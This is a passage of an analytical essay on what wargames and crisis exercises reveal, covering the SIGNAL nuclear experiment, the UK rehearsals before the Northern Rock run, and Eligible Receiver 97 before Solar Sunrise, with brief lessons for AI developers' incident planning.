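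It is difficult to tell whether archived games overstate or understate the restraint that leaders would show in a real crisis, because players know no one will die. If this makes nuclear weapons easier to use in a game, then players who still hold back provide fairly strong evidence of restraint. But it could also make restraint easier. An official playing in front of his colleagues may avoid nuclear weapons because he doesn't want to look reckless and losing an imaginary war does no real harm.

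Counting decisions in old records is also difficult. SIGMA II-64 would count as a game without nuclear use, but the players' restraint was only part of the reason. Blue turned down its commander's request, and Control had also ruled out nuclear weapons on the first day.

In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) value studies of past games, including Pauly's, but point out that organisers almost never repeated a game with the same scenario and starting conditions. If players held back in one game and escalated in another, researchers can't tell from the archive whether the cause was the weapons available, the scenario, the umpires or the personalities in the room.

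### SIGNAL

In Proud Prophet, the first nuclear weapons that Blue used were low-yield artillery shells. A single game can't show whether Weinberger would have crossed the nuclear threshold if Blue had only had larger weapons. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several US national laboratories built the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands (SIGNAL), which could address the general question of whether access to low-yield weapons makes players more likely to go nuclear.

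The researchers wanted to know whether nuclear use becomes more likely when arsenals include "tailored" weapons, such as precise low-yield bombs and devices designed to produce a strong electromagnetic pulse. Supporters argue that these weapons make threats more believable and so deter attacks. Critics think they could tempt commanders to consider using nuclear weapons, or blur the line between conventional and nuclear war.

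SIGNAL has three players, each running an invented country on a map of hexagons. Purple and Green have nuclear weapons, and Orange has only conventional forces. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, explain that players score by holding territory and by increasing their population and resources, and can win without fighting. Every round has three phases:

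- In the signalling phase, players openly place the actions they might take on the map, which lets them threaten or bluff. They can also trade and negotiate.
- In the action phase, they take turns and may carry out only the actions they have already placed, at the locations they chose.
- In the upkeep phase, the game works out the effects on each country.

Fixed rules determine what each action does, so no umpire can steer the result. Players can still talk to one another and invent their own alliances or arms control deals.

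The researchers varied only the weapons available to the two nuclear countries. In the control games both countries had only high-yield weapons, and in the treatment games both also had tailored ones. Players were assigned to the two versions at random so that, over many games, each version would have a similar mix of cautious and aggressive people. A different defence secretary might have changed the outcome of SIGMA or Proud Prophet, but one unusual player has little effect on the average across SIGNAL's games.

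### What SIGNAL found about low-yield weapons

*Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) reports 210 control games and 216 treatment games. Nuclear use was slightly more common when players had tailored weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out the last round didn't change this, which was sensible to check because a player who knows the game is about to end has no reason to worry about retaliation.

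Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, describe the results more positively, saying that SIGNAL gave "some support" to the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely and substitute for high-yield ones. They may be referring to the same slight trend or to a different analysis. The figures that Reinhardt and colleagues give better support the cautious reading, which leaves the question open.

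With this many games, the weapons could make a real difference without producing a statistically significant result. Suppose half of the games ended in nuclear use. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be √(0.25/210 + 0.25/216), or about 4.8 percentage points, so the gap would need to reach about 9.5 points to be significant. The experiment would usually miss a true increase of five points, which could matter a great deal in the real world. If some people played more than once, the games were not independent and the test was even weaker.

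Reinhardt and colleagues also looked at how conflicts developed. Among the games that included conflict, those with tailored weapons generally escalated faster. The researchers call this analysis preliminary. Looking only at games with conflict may also bias the comparison. If tailored weapons affect whether a conflict starts, this selection undoes the random assignment, and the two groups may no longer be alike.

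The lack of real deaths could also hide an effect. Critics of low-yield weapons worry that a leader who would recoil from destroying a city might accept a smaller explosion. A player in SIGNAL destroys coloured hexagons, and may feel little horror at using either kind of weapon. If so, the two versions of the game would produce similar results even if real leaders treated the weapons very differently. The team suggests other explanations, including that both nuclear countries always had matching arsenals, or that having nuclear weapons at all matters more than which kind.

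Lakkaraju and colleagues, who designed SIGNAL, argue that their players don't need to behave like real leaders because the aim is to find out how behaviour changes between two versions of a game. They say this comparison has internal validity even if players act unrealistically in both versions. They are right about internal validity, but a policymaker wants to know whether the change would also occur outside the game, and random assignment can't establish that.

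The researchers also used survey experiments as a benchmark. A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents different versions of a written scenario and asks what they would do. Respondents don't face an opponent who answers their threats, so comparing a survey with SIGNAL can help show how interaction changes people's choices. Green made a similar comparison between unaided judges and role-players, but he knew how his conflicts had ended.

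Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) also apply experimental methods to behaviour in crises, including the use of cyber capabilities. *Wargaming as a Methodology* presents their International Crisis Wargame as an example of the approach. Experimental games suit the study of cyber capabilities because there is so little history to learn from, and researchers studying AI incidents face the same difficulty.

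### Realism, control and the number of runs

Letchford and colleagues found that they had to give up realism to gain experimental control. The more detailed a scenario is, the more possible explanations there are for what players do. The designers used invented countries so that players' existing beliefs about Russia or China would not influence their decisions. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a weapon but harder to apply the result to real governments.

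The number of runs is another constraint. At SIGMA's rate of almost 1,000 hours per game, 426 games would have taken one person more than 200 years of full-time work, and it would have been hard to get LeMay to attend that many. The games compare as follows.

| Game | Players | How outcomes are decided | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA II-64 | Senior US officials | Control's judgement | 1 |
| Proud Prophet | Several hundred US officials and military staff | Control's judgement | 1 |
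| SIGNAL board game | Knowledgeable and expert players | Fixed rules | 44 by April 2019 |
| SIGNAL online | Anyone | Fixed rules | About 500 by 2020 |

The board and online versions of SIGNAL each have advantages. People around a board read one another's faces and argue, which makes the game more absorbing, but they had to record their own moves on worksheets, and the researchers could miss important remarks. The online version logs every move and message automatically. It also lets people play anonymously, which weakens personal relationships but may free players from acting as others expect someone from their organisation to act.

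A game must also be interesting enough for people to take it seriously. Goldblum and Reddie describe having to balance engaging play against realism and analytical usefulness, which they accept limited some of their creativity. A bored player may launch a nuclear weapon just to see what happens, and even precise results from hundreds of such games would not show how people behave in a real crisis.

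Giving up control has drawbacks too. Goldblum and Reddie share Rubel's worry that umpires can steer a game to suit its sponsor, but they still see a role for traditional games in exploring a problem, for instance to find out what information policymakers would need before deciding anything. It seems sensible to use free-form games to explore a problem and experiments to test what they reveal. Someone designing a controlled experiment in 1964 might not have thought to include Red's propaganda campaign, but once a free-form game had revealed it, a researcher could have tested how much it mattered.

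This suggests that an AI developer should start by running a few detailed games with real executives to discover what shapes their decisions, then run a simpler game many times, varying one factor, such as how far ahead a rival is.

### Whether other people can stand in for officials

Large experiments depend on players who are easier to recruit than national security advisers. Sandia's team says more than 1,000 people logged in to play SIGNAL, while Letchford and colleagues refer to "thousands of players". The 426 games in the main comparison could have involved at most 1,278 different people. SIGNAL's organisers reached some specialists, including at an event at Barksdale Air Force Base, but most online players were unlikely ever to advise a president.

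There are good reasons to doubt that members of the public can replace officials. Officials know which options the military can carry out, how allies are likely to react and what Congress would tolerate. They also have careers and departments to protect. LeMay's faith in bombing was inseparable from his Air Force career, and a student playing him for an afternoon would probably give up that faith more easily. If an organisation's behaviour comes partly from such loyalties, replacing its staff removes some of what the exercise is meant to study.

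Officials are not a neutral standard of good judgement. Some SIGMA players dismissed a result that contradicted their plans. Green's students forecast pay disputes well even though they were not managers, but a warning of a nuclear attack is much further from most people's experience.

Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the matter as an empirical question. They cite research showing that experts and non-experts both have cognitive biases, though perhaps different ones, and argue that data from non-experts can at least reveal the range of strategies people might try. That modest claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't justify treating the share of SIGNAL games that ended in nuclear use as the probability that officials would use nuclear weapons.

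The current evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Reinhardt and colleagues found only slight, statistically insignificant effects of tailored weapons in most demographic groups of players, but each group was smaller than the full sample, which made differences even harder to detect. Comparing expert board games with public online games also wouldn't separate the effect of expertise from that of playing around a table. A fair test would have officials and members of the public play the same version in the same format, with each group split at random between the two sets of weapons. Officials might use nuclear weapons less often overall but respond to low-yield weapons the same way students do. Students would then be poor substitutes for officials in predicting how often they use nuclear weapons, but good ones for studying the effect of low-yield weapons.

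## Bank failure exercises and the collapse of Northern Rock

Researchers can compare bank failure exercises with real bank failures, which they can't do for nuclear war games such as SIGNAL and Proud Prophet. In 2004 British officials rehearsed a crisis at a major financial institution, and in September 2007 they had to manage a real one at Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle. The rehearsal had exposed a serious weakness in the arrangements for handling a failing bank, and that weakness remained when customers began queuing to withdraw their money.

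### What the officials rehearsed

The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks, shared responsibility for financial stability and were known as the Tripartite Authorities. They began running exercises together in 2004, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), an audit for Parliament. The scenarios included a cyber attack on financial infrastructure, a flu pandemic and financial crises.

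One of the first exercises tested what the authorities could do if a major institution ran short of liquidity, the cash to pay its debts as they fall due. A bank can run short of cash while still owning more than it owes. If it owes more than it owns, it is insolvent, and an emergency loan only postpones the problem. The exercise did not test insolvency directly, but officials admitted in their report on it that thinking on how to deal with an insolvent firm whose failure could spread, and who would do it, was "relatively undeveloped".

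The exercise's most important finding was therefore about something it had not tested. Perhaps the players reached the end of the scenario and asked what would happen if the emergency loan wasn't enough. A good briefing paper could have raised the same question, so the finding is not strong evidence that the officials needed an exercise to find the gap.

In 2005 the authorities concluded that the law effectively gave them two options: let a bank fail and deal with the consequences, or bail it out. They did not think this would be enough in a crisis. UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), a summary of a later parliamentary inquiry, describes the gaps found in 2004 as gaps in the legal framework for protecting depositors. This is probably the same problem, because if a bank failed, insolvency law treated its depositors like any other creditors and could have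 kept them from their savings for months.

The authorities approved a programme of work on the problem in September 2005. Further exercises followed, and by March 2007 the authorities had decided to develop a special insolvency procedure for banks. In May, three years after the finding, they agreed to write a consultation document, which the Treasury planned to publish that autumn.

### The run of September 2007

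Northern Rock had grown into the fifth-largest mortgage lender in the UK. It got more than 70% of its funding from wholesale markets (other banks and investors), compared with an average of about 50% for UK banks. In August 2007, bad debts in the American mortgage market made banks reluctant to lend to one another, and Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for help.

The BBC reported Northern Rock's request for a loan at 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September 2007, according to the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, which MPs published in January 2008. The authorities settled the terms of the loan overnight and announced them at 7 am. Queues formed outside branches and the bank's website crashed. Over three days customers withdrew £4.6 billion, around a fifth of the bank's retail deposits. On Monday the Treasury announced that it would guarantee those deposits, and the queues disappeared.

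The authorities still lacked the legal powers they had identified as missing in 2005. Letting Northern Rock fall into administration, the ordinary insolvency procedure, would have shut depositors out of their accounts and might have cost taxpayers between £2 billion and £10 billion. Winding it down was impractical because the bank closed accounts by hand and expected to need 10 to 12 weeks to repay everyone, with mistakes in a quarter of cases. The government could not nationalise it either, because no law allowed this and none had been drafted. The Treasury therefore supported the bank during the search for a buyer, with guarantees that covered up to £51 billion of its liabilities. Parliament passed an emergency law in February 2008, and the government used it to nationalise the bank that month.

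Depositors also had good reason to queue, because the compensation scheme used "co-insurance", under which small savers could lose part of their money if a bank closed. The Treasury Committee called this model discredited. It also found that senior officials had failed to plan for announcing a guarantee, the measure that ended the queues. Even with the guarantee, customers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of September.

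The 2004 report and the later criticism match less closely on leadership. The question in the 2004 report was who would handle an insolvent bank, whereas the Treasury Committee criticised the wider arrangements for lacking a clear leadership structure and a strategy for communicating with the public. The Treasury's financial stability team was also small, with one senior civil servant and 16 officials, and three people in turn led its work on Northern Rock. However, the National Audit Office found that leadership became clear once one of the Treasury's most senior officials took charge in October.

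The exercise findings that the National Audit Office describes omit at least one legal obstacle. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, told MPs that four apparently unconnected laws had together prevented him from lending to Northern Rock in secret, according to *King questioned over Northern Rock debacle*. The rules on takeovers of listed companies had also prevented a quick sale. These laws made the run harder to avoid, so they mattered before insolvency did. Officials might have discovered the problem if an exercise had required them to draft the loan and get lawyers to approve it, instead of assuming that the Bank could lend.

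Northern Rock also kept selling risky mortgages during the rescue. The terms of its emergency loan required it to cut lending, and it did, but it still offered loans of up to 125% of a property's value. The National Audit Office counted more than £1.8 billion of these between September 2007 and February 2008. They made up about 30% of the company's new lending, up from 26% earlier in 2007, although around £1 billion of them honoured earlier commitments. The Treasury judged that the company had to keep lending to remain a going business. Even after nationalisation, the company planned to keep offering these loans, because a temporary halt would lower its profile with mortgage brokers and, it believed, its value to a future buyer.

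An AI developer might give similar reasons for continuing to train a model after an incident. The Tripartite exercises were meant to test the authorities' preparedness, so they were unlikely to show how a bank's managers would respond to that pressure.

### Whether the war game foresaw Northern Rock

In May 2009 the Financial Times reported that regulators had identified Northern Rock as the weak link in the banking system during secret "war games" in 2004. Calculated Risk's *U.K.: FSA Aware of Northern Rock Risks in 2004* (2009) reproduces another headline for the story, "War game saw run on Rock". The National Audit Office's account, however, names no bank and describes a test of the options available if a major institution had liquidity problems.

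Northern Rock was probably in the game. Cohen and Giles (2009), in *Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004*, wrote that regulators had confirmed that Northern Rock and a larger lender, HBOS, were central to it. But they also reported that regulators chose the scenario because they were already worried about such banks' dependence on wholesale funding. This weakness was therefore an input the designers chose, like the date of the Marines' landing in SIGMA II-64. The scenario was about turmoil in mortgage markets and foreign banks withdrawing their money, so it did not closely predict savers queuing in the street to withdraw theirs.

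The distinction got lost as the story spread. Business Recorder's *Risks to nationalised UK bank known in 2004* reported that the tests "found" that Northern Rock relied too heavily on wholesale borrowing. Spokespeople for the FSA and the Bank of England said the exercise was meant to identify weak regulatory practices, not to predict which bank would fail.

Cohen and Giles also reported, citing several people familiar with the exercise, that regulators concluded they couldn't force the banks to change. The banks were profitable and growing, and it seemed too hard to say that their business model was excessively risky. If so, the authorities didn't act on a second finding, which could have been more valuable than the first because a less fragile bank might never have needed rescuing. But the claim rests on unnamed sources, and the National Audit Office deliberately left the regulation of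 Northern Rock out of its audit.

Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, also exaggerated slightly when he said that "nothing much was done" about the weakness evident in 2004. The authorities studied the options and chose a new procedure, but they moved far too slowly for it to help in 2007.

### Why a correct finding changed so little

The Treasury did not regard the work as a priority while the economy was doing well and other crisis planning also needed attention. In its July 2009 reply to the Public Accounts Committee, the UK government added that reform was likely to need primary legislation, and that winning support and passing a law "was not going to be a quick matter". It accepted that officials had not pursued the problem with "sufficient vigour".

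These reasons are easy to sympathise with. In 2005 a minister would have had to use scarce parliamentary time to prepare for the failure of a large high-street bank, which Britain had not seen in living memory. That time would certainly have been lost immediately, while the preparation would have helped only if a bank got into trouble. In the SIGMA case, powerful officials disputed the conclusions drawn from the game. The Treasury largely accepted the conclusions of its exercise but still did little. This is harder to prevent because better evidence would not have helped.

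The failure of another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, suggests how much the missing powers mattered. The FSA declared it in default on 27 September 2008. Two days later the Spanish-owned bank Abbey National bought its deposits and branches, and the state took over the rest. Northern Rock's case had taken five months. The National Audit Office considered the new law crucial to the quick response, but officials had also learned from Northern Rock and had been watching Bradford & Bingley before it failed. Bradford & Bingley also depended less on wholesale funding than Northern Rock had.

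New powers might not have made the Treasury decide quickly in 2007 either. It began preparing for public ownership that September, but preferred to let the bank look for a private buyer. Its top official, Nicholas Macpherson, later told MPs that "five months of drift" had made a loss likely, according to City A.M.'s *Treasury official regrets slow Northern Rock nationalisation*. The Treasury's hesitation accounted for some of the expected cost to taxpayers, which UK Parliament's *Creation and Sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) put at about £2 billion.

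The National Audit Office recommended that the authorities agree an action plan with target dates after each exercise and check progress against it. An outsider assessing an AI developer could apply this advice by asking which problems found in the last exercise remain unfixed, and why. For example, an exercise might show that nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop a training run. Everyone may agree that this is a problem, but the fix could still be delayed until after the next launch.

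### Exercises between institutions

The 2004 exercise involved authorities in one country. When a bank operates in several, each government has to decide how far to rely on the others and may be tempted to protect its own depositors first. In April 2006 European regulators simulated the collapse of a big bank with operations in several large countries, to see whether central banks and finance ministries could contain the crisis together. Parker (2006) reported in the Financial Times that the exercise took place amid fears that these institutions were ill-prepared.

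The UK and the United States later held a similar exercise. BBC's *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?* reports that the chancellor and the governor of the Bank of England played through a global financial crisis with their American counterparts and others. Involving the real decision-makers reduced the guesswork, but promising to help a foreign regulator is still much easier in an exercise, where no taxpayers' money is involved.

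Some MPs thought such exercises were still too rare. UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash* reports that in March 2015 a committee recommended that the Treasury plan for a range of crises, including by holding war games with the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors. The Herald's *Key financial lessons not learned* quotes the committee's complaint that market-wide exercises had not comprehensively addressed a systemic collapse set off by an unexpected event. A Treasury spokeswoman replied that the committee had "entirely missed the point" and that the government had learned the lessons of the crisis.

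The Bank of England and the financial industry now run a regular series of sector-wide exercises called SIMEX. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a joint body of authorities and firms, develops them. In November 2018, 29 large firms and market infrastructures faced a simulated cyber attack that caused a long outage at a globally important bank. Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019) explains that one aim was to test whether the sector's response framework would let everyone coordinate. SIMEX 22 tested the collective response of 50 regulated firms for weak points, according to QA Financial's *UK market organises major op resilience exercise*.

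SIMEX 24 used a more extreme scenario, in which an infrastructure failure forced the whole sector to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24 testing the UK financial sector resilience* (2024). Such a restart requires decisions that no single bank can make, such as who restarts first and whether the others will accept its payments. Taylor Wessing's *Bank of England announces completion of latest exercise* (2024) says the joint group will use the findings to develop shared ways of reducing the risks. This plan does not show outsiders how well the firms coped.

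Finextra's *Bank of England publishes results of cyber-resilience simulation exercise* reports that the 2018 results showed the sector had carried out recommendations from the previous exercise. This is a clear improvement on 2004 to 2007, though the claim comes from the organisers. A permanent body responsible for the findings probably helps. The findings may also be easier to act on, since banks can agree on a new procedure among themselves without an Act of Parliament.

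### Why a stress test is not a substitute

A financial stress test estimates how much an institution would lose if conditions worsened. For example, the Treasury tested Northern Rock's business plan against a recession in which house prices fell by 20%. The company then lost £585 million in the first half of 2008, £314 million more than the plan's main forecast and also more than its recession forecast. Anyone can later compare the estimate from such a test with the accounts. The test cannot show whether ministers would hesitate to nationalise the bank, or who would reassure its customers. A simulation exercise can help researchers study those decisions, but it is a poor way to calculate losses.

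The Bank of England's cyber stress tests are less purely financial, but they still rely heavily on firms' own analysis. In 2022 the Bank asked providers and users of a retail payments scheme to "model the impact" of a disruption to data, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. The firms answered with estimates. Such a test can still identify which decisions matter. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) reports that important firms need to consider how their decisions during a disruption could affect financial stability. For example, a bank that cuts its connection to a damaged payment system may protect itself but make things worse for everyone else.

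A&O Shearman's *Bank of England System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise* explains that the Bank of England's exercise examined how a shock would affect important UK markets, not how resilient individual firms were. Adding up each firm's separate losses would miss part of the damage, because how a market fares depends partly on how firms react to one another, for instance whether they all try to sell at once.

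### Whether rivals would share bad news

Banks can coordinate their response only if they tell one another what has gone wrong, and they have commercial reasons not to. In an exercise, a bank that admits to an outage loses no customers and looks cooperative in front of its regulator, so banks are probably more open in exercises than in real crises. SIMEX's published aims and results, however, concern coordination. Better coordination in an exercise doesn't show that the same banks would be as frank when disclosure could hurt them.

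The Northern Rock case shows how damaging disclosure can be. The run began after the public learned that the bank had asked for help. King would have preferred to arrange a takeover before any announcement, so that customers woke up as "depositors of a larger and safer bank". In the summer of 2007, other banks also began holding on to cash in case they needed it themselves. This shows banks putting their own safety first under pressure, although it is evidence about lending rather than disclosure.

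Competitors have also cooperated in a real crisis. When Barings, a London bank, ran short of cash in 1890, the Bank of England persuaded other banks to share any losses before it lent Barings the money. The other banks had a strong interest in preventing a wider panic, and a trusted institution was coordinating them. Researchers could also study more recent events, such as the 2024 outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. They could compare what banks told one another during the outage, and how quickly, with the same banks' behaviour in SIMEX.

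A similar comparison would be useful for AI developers, who may have to decide whether to warn rivals about a dangerous failure in their own model. An exercise would test this decision more fairly if giving a warning could harm the player's business, for example by losing a major customer or delaying a launch.

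## Cyber exercises and the attacks that followed them

British officials had about three years between their bank failure exercise and the run on Northern Rock. The US Department of Defense had less than eight months between Eligible Receiver 97, a June 1997 exercise in which a government team broke into its computer networks, and Solar Sunrise, its code name for a series of real break-ins in February 1998. The department had so little time for reform that it was much the same organisation when it faced the real intruders. Comparing the two events is therefore a good way to check whether an exercise gives an accurate picture of an organisation, though it reveals little about whether exercises make organisations better.

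### Eligible Receiver 97

*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the scenario from declassified papers. A Red team from the National Security Agency, which specialises in intercepting communications, played the attackers: North Korea, Iran and Cuba, which were trying to force the United States to change its policies towards them. A Blue team from several agencies had to recommend how to respond.

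The exercise combined several of the forms described earlier. Attacks on electricity and emergency telephone lines in American cities happened only on paper, based on weaknesses the planners had assessed. The attacks on military networks were real, and their targets included the Pentagon's command centre and several major commands. Role-players also hijacked a ship at sea, and Blue received reports of attacks on satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilians held hostage.

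Officials called it a "no-notice" exercise, but some participants knew the crisis was not real. The Joint Staff (1997) activated a crisis team at 10 am on the first day with an order that named the exercise. The team's members may have had little time to prepare, but they knew the hostages were invented. A network administrator at one of the targeted commands may have known less, and would still have had to notice the intrusion.

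Red's chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, said his team had Blue "on the run by the third day" and did only about 30% of what it could have done. Attackers may overstate their success, but the defenders' side reached similar conclusions. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a 1999 Department of Defense briefing, lists the main observations. The armed forces had little ability to detect or assess an attack, no structure for coordinating their defence, and no way of working with the rest of the government, allies or private companies. National decision-making was too slow to keep up with the attacks.

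Some of the trouble came from not knowing what kind of event it was. Byron's *Observation Report*, a set of notes by a Marine Corps general, says it was hard to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the country. The distinction mattered because it helped determine whether the police or the armed forces should respond. An AI developer could have a similar problem if an alert might have been caused by an outside hacker, a careless employee or the model itself, since a different team might handle each.

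Byron also criticised the design of the exercise. His own branch of the Joint Staff, which dealt with plans and policy, had no explicit role, and none of the injects on the master list called for its involvement. When its officers tried to explain what an attack by a foreign state would mean for policy, others dismissed this as irrelevant. Only eight of them took part. Eligible Receiver was therefore much better at testing whether the armed forces could respond to an intrusion than whether the government would retaliate. An AI exercise that involved only security engineers would likewise reveal little about how the company's executives would respond.

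### What Solar Sunrise repeated

The real intrusions lasted from 1 to 26 February 1998. They reached at least 11 military systems, according to an FBI memo described by the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The systems were unclassified, but the armed forces used systems of this kind to manage the supplies, staff and payments they needed to deploy troops.

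The intrusions came as the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq. Investigators traced part of the intruders' route to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) describes how officials had to work out quickly whether they were facing ordinary hackers or an Iraqi attack. The intruders turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, guided by an Israeli teenager.

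During the crisis the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, asked a meeting of his senior cyber officials who was in charge. At first nobody answered, according to the Atlantic Council. The exercise had exposed this problem the previous June. Legal questions were also still causing delays. Harvard University, whose computers the intruders had passed through, gave the FBI system records on 13 February, but 11 days later the bureau was still collecting users' consent for a full backup.

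The table compares the findings of the exercise with the real intrusions and with the arrangements in place by the end of 1999.

| Finding in June 1997 | February 1998 | By the end of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody coordinated the defence | Nobody at first answered Hamre's question | A task force could direct the services' defence |
| Little ability to detect attacks | Detection systems still insufficient | The task force monitored networks around the clock |
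| Attackers hard to identify | Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were teenagers | Responsibility for attacks from abroad still unclear |
| Many legal questions open | Legal limits hindered the search | A military lawyer on the task force's staff |
| No way to work with other agencies | A new centre at the FBI coordinated the investigation | The centre had 79 FBI staff and 28 from other bodies |

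The 1999 briefing concluded that Solar Sunrise had "confirmed" the exercise's findings. The Joint Staff had an interest in saying so, since by then it had a new task force to justify. But Hamre's unanswered question and the FBI's wait for consent are independent evidence for the conclusion. The briefing gives no detection times for either event, so it can't show whether defenders noticed the real intruders sooner than they had noticed the NSA in the exercise.

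The attack itself was much less like the exercise. No hostile state was behind it, nobody attacked the electricity supply or took hostages, and the intruders did no serious damage to systems or data. Eligible Receiver accurately showed how the defenders would respond, even though it was a poor forecast of the attackers. Accuracy about the defenders is more useful, because their confusion came from their real organisation, whereas the organisers had invented the attackers.

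The exercise might have made officials quicker to suspect a foreign government, since its scenario had Iran and North Korea as the attackers, but there is little evidence that it did. The Marines' departure for the Gulf was reason enough to worry about Iraq. The 1999 briefing rates hackers as the most likely explanation, but it was written after the arrests.

### Deciding who was in charge

Technical follow-up to the exercise began almost immediately. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted briefing from the following weeks, says the NSA had already passed on 80% of the weaknesses on its list and expected to pass on the rest by August. Specialists were due to visit all the listed targets by 3 July, and the Joint Staff planned to test its fixes in later exercises.

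Deciding who should be in charge took much longer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to create a task force only in August 1998, 14 months after the exercise and about six months after the real attack. The defence secretary signed its charter that December, according to the U.S. Air Force's *JTF Computer Network Defense*. The task force began limited work on 30 December and reached full strength in June 1999, two years after the exercise.

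The services disagreed about how much control to give up. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) describes a plan to give the task force automatic authority over a unit's systems once the alert reached a certain level. The Navy resisted, and it had a reasonable case, because taking over a unit's computers could disrupt its other work. It also objected to a draft that gave both top jobs to Air Force officers. Managers of an AI product might similarly object to giving a security team the power to shut down systems their customers were using.

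The new body was mainly responsible for attacks that crossed organisational boundaries or had widespread or critical effects, as Healey (1999) explained to Air Force colleagues in *Talking Paper on Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense*. This made good reporting essential, because if ten bases each saw a minor intrusion, nobody would recognise a wider attack unless they all reported it.

It is hard to say how much the exercise contributed to the reform. General John Campbell, the task force's first commander, said that Eligible Receiver was "really the whole reason" the task force existed and that the exercise had frightened a lot of people. However, the Department of Defense's *Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force* says that the department had "long recognized" the need for someone to be in charge during an attack. If so, the exercise made a known problem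 harder to ignore, much as the SIGMA games seem to have made existing doubts about bombing more vivid. The timing suggests that the exercise was not enough to bring about the reform without a real attack.

In the Department of Defense, the Army, Navy and Air Force competed for money and posts, but the defence secretary could settle their disputes. If an exercise showed that several competing AI companies needed a shared response to a dangerous incident, none of them could order the others to join. A government might be able to, or the companies could agree in advance on a body with limited powers, but either would probably take longer than fixing the security flaws that the exercise exposed.

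### What live tests can measure

Before Eligible Receiver, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Defense Department's networks, had been attacking the department's systems to test them. *Defense Information Security*, a 1996 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says that 65% of these attacks succeeded. DISA estimated that defenders detected and reported only about one attack in 150.

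Some defenders noticed an attack and did not report it. Route Fifty's *Directive will help shore up security, experts say* (1998) gives a detection rate of 4% and a reporting rate of 1% for the same tests. By these figures, most detected attacks went unreported, although the two rates are not exactly comparable because the article counts detection by network and reporting by attack. An organisation with this problem could spend heavily on better detection and still leave its leaders unaware of attacks.

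A tabletop exercise can't reveal either failure. The facilitator starts by telling the players about the attack, so the exercise doesn't test how long they would take to detect it. It also gives a misleading time for escalation, which means passing the problem to someone with more authority. A player can say "I'd call the duty officer" in two seconds, but in a live test the duty officer may be on another call, or the engineer may spend an hour checking the evidence for fear of looking foolish.

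Finding gaps in authority does not require a live test, though. A facilitator could have asked Hamre's officials who was in charge and learned the answer within minutes. It makes sense to run a tabletop exercise first, because timing how fast an alert reaches the person in charge is of little use if nobody has that job.

CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme for testing large financial firms, uses live systems. Specialists imitate real attackers, and only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. As in the hospital drills, the secrecy keeps staff from being more alert than usual. An announced test can still show whether staff have the skills and tools to stop an attack, but it probably overstates how well they would do on an ordinary day. A team that fails an announced test is unlikely to do better without warning.

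Live tests also disrupt real work, which limits what they can show. Staff were still restoring systems in the weeks after Eligible Receiver. A bank would be reluctant to let testers interrupt real payments, so a test usually has to stop before executives would face angry customers. Similarly, a test using a fake alert at an AI developer would probably stop short of halting a training run.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

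Participants often praise exercises. One senior defence official called Eligible Receiver the "most interesting, informative, and challenging exercise" in a long time, according to the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021). This praise shows that the official valued the exercise, but not whether the department became better at stopping intruders. People can enjoy an exercise without learning much from it, and may dislike one that showed them what they were doing wrong.

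There is little evidence about later performance, and it does not show a clear improvement. Eight months after the exercise, intruders entered military systems through a well-known flaw. This doesn't prove that the technical follow-up failed, because the planned visits were to the exercise's targets, and most of the sites hit in February were air bases. But it does suggest that fixing only the places an exercise tested is not enough. In August 1998, DISA staff said that the networks that had failed the 1996 test would fail it again. They presented this as an estimate and had not repeated the test, but it deserves some weight because people seldom exaggerate their own organisation's weaknesses in public.

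Performance may have improved once the task force existed. Jackson (1999) reports in *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* that when the Melissa virus spread by email in the spring of 1999, the department's emergency team produced a fix within 12 hours. But the virus struck on a Friday, which gave the team a quiet weekend, and the task force's chief of operations said they had been lucky that it did little damage. The response also can't be compared directly with the response to Solar Sunrise, because a virus is a different problem from an intruder.

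Michael Vatis, who ran the new FBI centre, said the Solar Sunrise investigation ended quickly because one body coordinated it. The FBI found the Californian teenagers within four weeks. But Vatis was judging his own organisation, and nobody can know how long the search would have taken without it. The evidence that the exercise and the attack together changed the organisation is stronger than the evidence that those changes made it faster or more reliable.

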